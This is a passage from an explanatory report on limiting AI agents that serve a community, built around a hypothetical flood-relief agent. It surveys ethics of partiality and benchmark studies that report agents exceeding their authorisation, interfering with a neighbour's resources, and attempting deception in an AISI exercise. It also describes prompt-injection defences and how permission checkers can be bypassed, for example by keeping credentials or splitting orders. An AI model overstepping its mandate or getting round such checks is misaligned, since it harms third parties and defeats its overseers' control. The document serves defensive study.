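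Mathematically, the weight on Downford's welfare can be any number, including a negative one, which would reward the agent for hurting Downford. The case for giving one's own people more weight rests on special obligations, which are duties owed to particular people because of a relationship with them. Most people think parents should look after their own children first, and many regard loyalty to a town or country as a virtue. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, divides the main defences of such partiality into appeals to the special value of projects, relationships, and individuals. Upford can appeal to a relationship, because its residents paid for the pumps and elected the council, which promised them help.

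Impartialists reply that one person's good matters as much as another's. Henry Sidgwick thought this self-evident "from the point of view... of the Universe". In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Special Obligations*, distinguishes the complaint of insiders, who ask why they should have to do more for certain people, from that of outsiders, who ask why those people should get more. Downford makes the outsiders' complaint, because flooding is as bad for its residents as for those of the other town.

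Some well-known objections to impartiality don't apply to software. Bernard Williams argued that strict impartiality damages a person's integrity by treating their deepest commitments as no more important than anyone else's. James Griffin held that nobody can flourish without becoming partial to particular people and causes. Upford's agent has no personal relationships or life of its own to protect, so any reason for it to favour Upford has to come from the council and the residents it acts for. Common-sense morality also expects public officials to be impartial in their work, which supports treating Upford's own households strictly according to need.

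A more promising defence justifies partial duties on impartial grounds. Brad Hooker argues that impartial principles can select rules that allow plenty of partiality, such as a rule that parents care for their own children. Frank Jackson argues that even someone devoted to everyone's good would do best by concentrating on a small group. By this reasoning, Upford's agent should look after Upford because it knows the streets, but this argument for a division of labour works only if somebody is also looking after Downford. Nor does it justify fast pumping, which gains Upford an extra 0.2 million but costs Downford an extra 1.5 million. The familiar examples of justified partiality mostly concern whom to help, and a father's right to feed his own children first doesn't entitle him to take his neighbours' food.

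Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* on AI systems that serve individual users. They accept that an assistant may be somewhat partial to its user, but count it as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, or society at the user's expense, for example by unduly restricting the user for a collective goal. They think that what counts as disproportionate should depend on principles people have settled through fair public deliberation. They also doubt that weighing interests is always the right method, because people have rights. If Downford's residents have a right not to have a neighbour pump water into their homes, that right is much more like a limit on what the agent may do than a consideration for it to weigh.

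### The charge of parochialism

Tang's "parochial moral scope" draws on care ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists parochialism among the standard criticisms of that school. Joan Tronto, a founder of the political branch of care ethics, observed in *Beyond Gender Difference* (1987) that people care most for those emotionally, physically and culturally close to them. An ethic built on care could therefore become a defence of caring only for one's own family, group or nation. It could also protect bad relationships, because a theory that starts by preserving existing ties has little basis for asking whether they should be preserved. Universal principles avoid this by starting from the equal worth of everyone.

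Tronto argued that the legitimacy of care ethics depends on a political theory that shows how institutions could widen the boundaries of care. She did not conclude that it should give way to universal principles. Others have since extended care ethics well beyond the household. Held's *Care and Justice in a Global Context* (2004) applies it to international relations, and Alegría's *Ética del cuidado y nuestras obligaciones morales con los geográficamente distantes* (2025) considers obligations to people far away.

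Tang and Green embrace the charge of parochialism. In Civic AI's answers to critics, they write that for an AI system, "parochialism becomes boundedness". They add that care is always care for something in particular, and that a gardener who claims to tend the entire biosphere tends no garden. They admit that boundedness can become insularity, but regard this as an engineering problem rather than a refutation.

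This reply is a good answer to the fear of an agent that tries to run everything, but Tronto was worried about people whom nobody cares for. Tang's river guardian could flood the forest without trying to manage it. The reply limits the agent's authority but leaves open whose welfare it considers. An agent can serve one community without pushing that community's problems onto its neighbors.

Other parts of the proposal come closer to answering Tronto. Tang accepts that perfectly loyal systems can still come into conflict, and says in the DeepMind talk that a kami is not "the voice of a closed community". Tang and Green also require basic rights to be in place before any bargaining begins, which would act as a limit on harm. Civic AI ends its account of local stewards by picturing river guardians who each keep their own bank and share warnings upstream and down. Upford's agent would need either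 to give some positive weight to Downford's welfare or to have an explicit duty to send those warnings, since a limit on harm alone would never lead it to send them.

### What language models do with a group label

In the grid experiments, a programmer set how much the agents cared about others by writing a coefficient into their reward. A language model has no such setting. Developers shape its behaviour by training it on people's ratings or on written principles, and one of those principles could be that Downford's losses count for a fifth of Upford's. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model to give outsiders a particular weight and then measured the weight it applies when it acts. Gabriel and colleagues point out that raters' preferences can govern how a model treats people quite unlike the raters. A panel of raters drawn entirely from Upford might teach an agent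 to care less about Downford than the council intended.

More is known about what models do without special training. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a classic psychology experiment in which researchers assign people at random to meaningless groups and ask them to divide resources between two strangers, one from each group. People often favour their own group. Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports a version with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds in which each divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent a series of single decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see the group labels.

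When the agents could keep nothing, a label alone often produced strong favouritism. In GPT-5.6 Terra, it widened the gap between the two recipients by 9.6 points out of a possible 10. When the agents could keep points, the label's effect on that model fell to about 2.3, and what the agents had seen their group do mattered more. A relief agent keeps none of the money it hands out, so Upford's case looks more like the version where labels had the larger effect.

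By contrast, the label had almost no effect on the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But when Chen gave the models invented histories in which each group had favoured its own members, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, Sonnet by 5.7 and Opus by only 0.8. When the history showed an agent's group favouring the other side, every model in the study also favoured the other side. Upford's agent might therefore learn partiality from the council's old minutes, whatever its instructions about Downford.

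Chen told the agents which group they belonged to but did not instruct them to serve it. An instruction from a principal would probably have a stronger effect than a label, but that is a guess. A council that has chosen a weight of 0.2 also does not want an even split. By default, a model may give outsiders more or less weight than the mandate calls for.

Partiality can also enter through what an agent believes. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) studies this by having an agent choose between answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. Suppose Upford's agent does give Downford's welfare a weight of 0.2, but trusts Upford's flood reports over Downford's and so estimates Downford's losses at half their true size. Fast pumping then appears worth 0.84 and slow pumping 0.79, so the agent pumps fast, although it would have pumped slowly with accurate estimates. Halving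 the estimate has the same effect as halving the weight, but checking only the weight would not reveal it.

For the pumps, the council could take the weighing away from the language model. A flood model that both towns accept could estimate the losses, a few lines of ordinary code could apply the weight and the limit, and the language model could carry out the result. An engineer from Downford could then read the weight in the code. This works because the pumps offer only a few options with measurable effects. It wouldn't help with the many smaller judgements the agent makes in words, such as how hard to look for a builder when the claimant lives in Downford.

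## How well agents keep to a scope stated in words

The easiest way to limit an agent's authority is to write the limit into its instructions. Upford's council could tell its agent to drain the streets, arrange emergency repairs and leave the sluice gate to the engineer. Nothing would force the agent to comply, but if it nearly always did, the council might need few other controls. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents comply by giving them a task, a limit and the technical means to ignore it.

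### A test that leaves both paths open

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorised. They wrote each case as an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one case, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's code in a forum reply. The benchmark scores completing the task separately from exceeding authorisation, and this agent did both. A contract for Upford might have "get Mill Street drained" as the instruction, a dry street as the criterion, and opening the sluice gate, or paying someone else to open it, as the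 forbidden actions.

The agent sees the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions, and the researchers checked that nothing else in the task revealed the list. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated email, files and other services. The sandbox doesn't block the forbidden action, because the test is whether the agent itself avoids it, and there is always a legitimate way to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, refuses anything the contract forbids, and otherwise stays silent.

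Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, and Zhang and colleagues list fourteen kinds. For example, the instruction may be vague, the proper procedure may take more steps than a shortcut, a tempting item may sit just outside the task, or somebody with no authority may make the forbidden action sound reasonable. Two of the fourteen, planted text that orders the action and a forged approval, are malicious. The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs.

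Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. The rate was almost the same when agents completed the task, with a forbidden action in 19.1 percent of those runs. Another model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with the model in 97 cases about whether the agent had exceeded its authorisation.

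Every task came from a known failure and contained a temptation, so these figures don't mean that an agent oversteps on one ordinary errand in five. But the judge looked only for the listed actions and would have missed any others. If Upford's agent met ten comparable situations in its six weeks, each with an independent 19.2 percent chance of overstepping, the chance of at least one breach would be 88 percent. At the lowest rate in the study, it would be 67 percent.

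### What raises and lowers the rate

| Comparison | Runs that exceeded authorisation | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | No |
| Forbidden action does direct harm / does none | 17.9% / 20.8% | No |
| Malicious injection / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% | Yes (*p* = 0.002) |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |

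More reasoning made almost no difference overall. It moved individual combinations of model and harness by up to six points in either direction, but none of those changes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The second row comes from 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action would cause a direct safety or privacy harm. Agents overstepped about as often in both versions. A safety test that measures only damage would therefore pass an agent that tidies up files nobody asked it to touch.

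The third row shows that, in 87 pairs of tasks, ordinary pressure led agents astray more often than planted commands did. This held for all four models. It may be because developers have worked hard to teach models to distrust planted commands, though the study doesn't test that. For Upford, a request from a sympathetic shopkeeper whose flooded cellar is just over the town boundary may be a greater danger than a fraudster's hidden instructions.

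In about a third of the runs, agents asked the user something before finishing, and those runs contained fewer breaches. The association held after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because whatever makes an agent ask may also make it hold back. The simulated user also answered at once and never wavered, whereas a duty officer woken at night might approve almost anything.

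### Judging an action and taking it

Asking an agent in advance what it would do is a poor check on what it will do. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, compared models' judgements with their actions. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to three o'clock. The user asked for the move in one scenario, but only for a report on calendar conflicts in the other.

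Ten models judged every scenario five times. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model chose to act, ordered from largest drop to smallest.

| Feature changed | Change in the rate of acting |
| --- | --- |
| The user did not ask for the action | −100 to −78.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | −65.0 to 0 |
| Nobody can undo the action | −63.3 to −16.7 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

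Scope had by far the most consistent effect. The models kept to it more strictly than the three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios, whose votes for acting fell only from 80.6 to 52.8 percent. Whether other people would see the result had little effect on the models' decisions. That should concern a council whose agent handles damage claims, because a list of flooded households is harmless in a private folder but much less so on the town's website. The evidence on each feature is thin, however, because it rests on only three families of scenario per feature, and about half the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

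Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging. The rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 19.2 to 15.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. The models had to devise their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, and they read nothing about permission. Asking less often also doesn't necessarily mean overstepping more, since an agent can stay within its task without asking anything. Still, a council that questioned its agent about the sluice gate before switching it on would mainly learn how the agent answers questions, and less about how it would act.

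### Writing the rule down

In most of these scenarios, nobody had told the model exactly where the limit was. The results were very different when Pochampally supplied written rules and all the facts needed to apply them. One rule let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Three models scored between 97.3 and 100 percent, based on the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. None attempted an unauthorised action, and their only errors were needless questions. The same models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a test of retail customer service.

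Work on coding agents gives a similar result for whole tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on 128 maintenance jobs each, such as clearing out old files, with deliberately loose requests. Claude Code made changes outside the intended scope in 13 of its jobs, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54. Of the 143 proposed actions that were out of scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. When the researchers added a statement to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and component, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that removing the text that stated what the user had consented to raised overreach by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

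Much overstepping, then, is a failure to guess a limit that nobody wrote down, and the council can do something about that. "Help Upford recover from the flood" leaves nearly everything to the agent's judgement. A better clause would read:

> The agent may start and stop the four Mill Street pumps. It may order drainage and emergency repairs at the addresses on the attached list. It must ask the duty engineer before ordering any work that would move the sluice gate, whoever carries out the work.

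The agent can check each of these sentences against a fact, such as a pump number or an address. The clause states both what is allowed and what needs approval, which should reduce needless questions. Its last five words cover the contractor who could wind the gate open by hand.

The council should not expect 97 percent in practice, though. Yang and colleagues tested only complete, correct scope statements, which they took from the benchmark's answer key. Upford's council has no answer key, and it will remember the sluice gate but forget the culvert behind the school. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given an explicit scope matches text instead of working out boundaries, so it may not notice that the culvert raises the same problem as the gate.

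Clear rules are also of little use without the facts needed to apply them. Yang and colleagues tested models that approve or block another agent's actions. These checkers had an explicit rule about whose jobs the agent could cancel, but they missed 60 percent of the forbidden cancellations when they saw little more than a job number, and 4 percent when they also saw the earlier output showing whose job it was. A work order that gives only a claim number would also leave out the address. Some parts of a mandate, such as putting the greatest need first, can't be reduced to a list of facts.

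### When staying in bounds means failing

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks, each with an explicit scope and a goal that the agent can reach only by going outside that scope. Agents in the earlier experiments could obey the rule and still do the job, or at least ask, but here the right response was to stop and report. Eight models stayed in scope in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of their runs. Whether the scope came as a casual message or as a formal brief with headings made no significant difference.

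Claude Opus 4.8 was better at the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed in scope more often, by 35.6 percentage points, so weakness doesn't fully explain restraint. Caldwell and colleagues regard their violation rates as an upper limit for situations where a legitimate route exists. The models and tasks differ too much from those of Yang and colleagues for a direct comparison, but clear wording seems to work much better when the agent can complete its task within scope. A mandate could therefore define an acceptable failure. For example, if the pumps can't drain Mill Street, the agent would report this and stop. Nobody appears to have tested how much such a clause helps.

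In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions, including attempts at deception, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer turned down the most serious attempt.

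AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid such actions, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

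*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes the experiment most like the case of Upford and Downford. Two agents with neighbouring responsibilities shared a system where either could interfere with the other's resources, and each had a written record of the resources assigned to it. In one version, the agents prepared rival software releases. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating its neighbour, whether its list of possible actions included interference, and whether the list stated the payoff. When the list left interference out, three models never interfered, though they still had the tools to do so. With all three inducements present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. A council that wants its agent to leave Downford's equipment alone should therefore avoid listing interference with that equipment as a possible action, and avoid ranking the agent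 against Downford's.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs, though Opus may have recognised that it was in a test. The models cited harm or fairness in about 88 percent of cases, and ownership or scope in only about 28 percent. This is reassuring for Downford when the harm is plain, but an agent that stays out of its neighbour's affairs only to avoid harm might step in whenever it thinks it would be helping.

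### What users report

User reports can reveal everyday problems that tests built around temptation can't. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding, and found 6,623 accounts of an agent handling delegated work in a way its user did not expect. In 15.7 percent of these accounts, the agent misjudged how much freedom it had. This group includes agents that acted outside the task (7.5 percent of all accounts) and agents that took consequential steps without asking (4.2 percent). Another 13 percent fell into a separate category, in which the agent ignored an explicit instruction, so agents don't always follow written rules in everyday use.

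These figures are shares of complaints, not rates of failure. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a kind of failure and how common it was among the participants. More worryingly, participants expected the most serious failures, including taking a consequential step without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Upford's council would notice a needless question at once, but it might not notice an unwise order to a contractor until the invoice arrived.

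To prevent a repeat, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, however, they tended to propose changing its permissions, which puts the limit in software.

### A user is not a town

In all this research, one user, client or employer sets the boundary, which encloses a set of files, accounts or machines. There seems to be no published test of whether an agent confines itself to one community or jurisdiction. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is the closest in subject, but it tests whether agents break EU law when they carry out ordinary requests, and an agent could obey EU law while working for the wrong community.

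The results may not apply to a community, which is a harder kind of boundary. A single user knows what the instruction meant and can answer a question about it, but Upford's agent would hear from councillors, engineers and several thousand residents, who may want incompatible things. A computer usually records who owns a file, whereas the standing of the caravan park's tenants is disputed. The runs in AuthorizationBench were also limited to five minutes, while Upford's mandate lasts six weeks.

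Even a single user's request can be hard to apply when it turns on a word like "dates", which is much plainer than "residents". In one of the three runs where the human checker and the judging model disagreed, a performer asked the AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human thought this went beyond the request, and the model did not.

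## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

Written instructions limit an agent only if it follows them, but access control works regardless, because separate software decides whether each operation runs. To turn on a pump, a language model has to produce a tool call, which is a request made up of a tool's name and some arguments, such as `start_pump(pump = "Mill-2", flow = 120)`. A checker outside the model compares the call with a policy, a set of machine-readable rules, and either passes the call to the pump controller or refuses it. If it refuses, it usually returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The checker evaluates only the call, so it applies the same rules even if the model has misread its task or fallen for a fraudster's hidden instructions.

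Two old principles of computer security apply here. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Complete mediation means that every protected operation passes through the check. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude from complete mediation that software should authorise each tool call when it happens, rather than rely on broad trust granted at the start. A system can satisfy one principle without the other. If the checker examines every call but the policy allows all of them, the agent has far too much privilege. A strict policy does little to limit the agent if it can bypass the check by opening the pump maker's website in a browser and pressing the buttons there.

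Many agents lack a check of this kind. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The frameworks controlled which tools an agent had, but by default they did not authorise individual calls. If Upford's agent were built on such a framework, giving it the pump tool would let it run any pump on the network at any speed. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports a test of agents under attack in which broad credentials let through 1,649 requests outside the task, while three narrower arrangements let through none.

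The checker could itself be a language model, but this would bring back the problem the checker is meant to solve. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a checker is right 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1 percent. It also warns that a check works only where the software can determine what an operation means. If Upford's agent ran the pumps by clicking on a control screen, the checker would receive only a click at certain coordinates, and nobody can write a sensible flow limit in terms of clicks.

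### A policy for Upford

Upford's policy could be quite short:

```
forbid start_pump, order_work
    when time > 14 March, 18:00

allow start_pump
    when pump in {Mill-1, Mill-2, Mill-3, Mill-4}
    and flow <= 150 litres per second

allow stop_pump
    when pump in {Mill-1, Mill-2, Mill-3, Mill-4}

allow order_work
    when firm in {Hale Drainage, Orchard Builders}
    and address in relief_list
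    and price <= 5,000

allow send_message
    when recipient in {duty engineer, claimants, the two firms}

refuse everything else
```

The end date doesn't apply to `stop_pump`, because an agent that lost all its permissions at six o'clock with four pumps running couldn't turn them off.

On 2 March the agent asks to start Mill-2 at 120 litres per second. The checker first looks for a rule that forbids the request and finds none, because the end date has not passed. It then looks for a rule that allows the request. Mill-2 is on the list and 120 is below the limit of 150, so the checker adds the pump login and sends the command. The agent never sees the login. If it did, it could submit a harmless request, keep the login and then operate the pumps without the checker.

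An hour later the agent calls `open_gate(gate = "lower sluice")`. No rule forbids or allows this, so the checker refuses it under the last line of the policy. That line also protects the culvert behind the school, which the council forgot to mention. But the checker also refuses useful actions that the council forgot to list. If an engineer hires a fifth pump on the third day, the agent can't start it until someone changes the list.

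A stricter design would hide a dangerous tool from the agent until it is needed. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a design that reveals a high-risk tool only when the tool is a necessary step towards the goal and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. In tests, this stopped planted instructions from triggering the hidden tools, but the protection failed when an attacker could forge the confirmation. Upford could hide `order_work` until the duty engineer had confirmed the damage. Hiding tools in this way fits Kanchi's finding that three models left a neighbour's resources alone when their list of actions did not include interference.

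### Where the rules come from

The council could write these rules by hand, which assumes that their author can foresee what the agent will need. That is fairly realistic for four pumps over six weeks, but not for a general assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers know what the app does and can declare its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent gets a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be for something quite different. Researchers have therefore tried to derive a policy from each task.

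*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that limits what an agent may do for each request. A language model reads the user's request along with context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of email addresses, and writes a policy with a reason for each rule. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. When a user called Alice asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy allowed messages only from Alice, to addresses at her workplace, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade deleting anything. The policy-writing model never reads the emails, so an attacker can't use them to change the rules, but it also can't foresee what a task like "do what my manager's email asks" will require. Conseca depends on the model understanding the request and the developer trusting the right information.

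*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after a tool returns a result. If the new policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies, so a planted instruction can't add permissions without approval even if it fools the model.

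Suppose Upford's agent learns from a claim that the flooded house is 14 Mill Street. Progent could immediately restrict the agent's next work order to that address, but someone would have to approve adding the fifth pump. Progent also supports fixed rules that override anything the model writes, so the council could write the policy above by hand and let a model tighten it for each claim. This approach relies on the first policy being sound and on someone reading each expansion before approving it.

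A third source of rules is users' preferences, which users state or software predicts from their past decisions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines these preferences with rules derived from the task. It uses the scopes of OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. Each scope covers a group of operations, such as reading email. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers every step with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight depends on how many operations it allows. It then asks the user to allow these scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse them.

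Although the calculation is exact, the scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a kind of operation, whereas a task needs one operation with particular details. In Upford, a scope might cover "pump control" with no limit on flow. Counting operations is also a rough measure of privilege, since permission to delete one file may be more dangerous than permission to read ten. Zhu and colleagues do allow for other formulas.

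There may be no single least set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their answer is unique. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that even a perfect calculation can start from an unnecessarily intrusive plan. Upford's agent could dry a cellar by running a pump, which sends water to Downford, or by hiring a firm with a tanker, which costs money. Each plan needs a permission that the other doesn't, so the council has to decide whether it would rather risk its budget or harm to Downford before it can say which plan needs less permission.

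### What the checks stop, and what they get wrong

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defence and 1.0 percent with Progent, while the agent remained about as good at its tasks. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The AgentDojo result came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Only 6 percent of the policy updates were expansions, so a careful user would have had little to review. When a person reviewed them, no attacks succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5 percent with it.

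The early results for Conseca are more modest. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks, and over five trials it completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion averaged 12.2, but it didn't stop the agent from following a planted instruction to forward emails about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. It also refused some actions by mistake. For example, it wouldn't let the agent create an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way.

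MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the time an agent took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed the user's confirmation for 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. Upford's duty engineer might tolerate the lower figure. Zhu and colleagues also used their method to check real products, and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, though the connector was advertised only for reading them.

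A low rate of successful attacks can make a policy look tighter than it is, because the agent may never have proposed a call that the policy would have wrongly allowed. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing the defences directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls the task needed and calls it didn't, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. One task was to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing payment to 1,200. Progent's policy allowed the correct change, but it would also have allowed a payment of 0 or 0.01. Upford would have the same problem if its policy named the pumps but didn't limit the flow.

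The table shows results for Progent and three other systems, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or making the decisions. Permission Assistant predicts what a user would allow, AC4A writes one policy per task, and CaMeL tracks where the values in a call came from. The second column weights each unneeded call by its potential harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The third column covers all the calls the agent was entitled to make.

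| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without / with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% / 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% / 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% / 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% / 50.5% |

The differences in the second column are too small to rank the systems reliably, but the systems differ greatly in how much they interfere with legitimate work. Progent refused more than a fifth of the legitimate calls without losing any tasks overall, whereas AC4A refused somewhat more and its task completion fell by 35 percentage points. A single refusal can end a task if the agent has no other way to complete it, but otherwise does little harm. A council that wants to know how its policy affects the agent's work should therefore look at which calls the checker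 refuses as well as how many, since one refused call to stop a pump might matter more than twenty refused orders for sandbags.

Looser systems interrupt less. The Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allowed 30.1 percent of the unneeded calls by the same weighted measure. A list of permitted tool names, with no conditions on their arguments, would have allowed 35.5 percent. In a smaller sample, Auto mode refused only 1.3 to 2.5 percent of the legitimate calls. Its task completion fell from 92.4 to 89.0 percent.

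A history of the user's past decisions can make the predictions stricter. With this history, Permission Assistant allowed 2.2 percent of unneeded calls instead of 8.1 percent, but it also allowed fewer of the calls that tasks required. However, Sharma and colleagues had to build the history from the benchmark's correct answers, and no real user is that consistent. Upford's agent also has no single user whose past decisions it could learn from.

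The systems are also not fully predictable. Progent's check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical inputs, any two of Progent's runs agreed on 92.5 to 95.3 percent of calls. Upford can avoid this variation because its task is narrow enough for someone to write the main rules by hand. On the second benchmark in the Progent study, handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero.

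### Passing on less than one holds

Suppose Upford's agent starts a second agent to watch Mill-2 overnight. The second agent needs a credential, a piece of data that proves to the pump server what its holder may do. If the second agent receives a copy of the first agent's credential, it can run all four pumps and order building work. Safe delegation needs a credential whose permissions the holder can narrow but not widen.

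Macaroons, a format that Google researchers published in 2014, have this property. The pump server keeps a secret key *k*. It issues a credential with an identifier *n* and a tag *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *n*), where HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "Mill-2 only", the first agent computes:

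*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

The first agent gives the second agent *n*, *c*₁ and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The second agent can add another restriction, such as "until 6 a.m.", by using *t*₁ as the key in the same way. It can't remove "Mill-2 only", because a valid tag without that restriction would require *t*₀. When a request arrives, the server uses *k* to recompute the whole chain of tags, then checks the call against every restriction. The first agent can delegate without asking the council for a new credential, and no agent that receives the credential can expand its permissions.

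This keeps authority from widening, but somebody still has to choose how far to narrow it. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which describes a system for programming agents, the agent that delegates a subtask also proposes how much authority to pass on, under a ceiling set for the whole task. An agent can follow these rules and still defeat their purpose by always proposing the ceiling. Restrictions can also get lost between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who permits one summary to go to one person, while the mail service receives a credential that only permits sending mail, so it can check the credential correctly and still deliver anything to anyone. If Upford's pump server can't interpret flow limits, the checker has to enforce them.

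Even a well-narrowed credential doesn't control what several calls add up to. Upford's policy allows each pump 150 litres per second, so four permitted calls produce 600. If the hydrologist considers only 400 safe, the checker has to keep a running total:

```
forbid start_pump when total_flow + flow > 400
```

With three pumps already running at 120, the checker would now refuse a fourth at the same speed, though it would have allowed that call on its own. The 5,000 limit on work orders has the same weakness, since the agent could split a job of 40,000 into ten orders of 4,000. A session limit can cap the total for each address, or forbid a particular sequence, such as ordering work at a house after rejecting its claim. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history and a budget for each session to reject forbidden combinations. Its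 guarantee depends on the restrictions being adequate and on the checker deciding one request at a time. Otherwise two requests could arrive together, and the checker could approve both against the same spare 40 litres per second.

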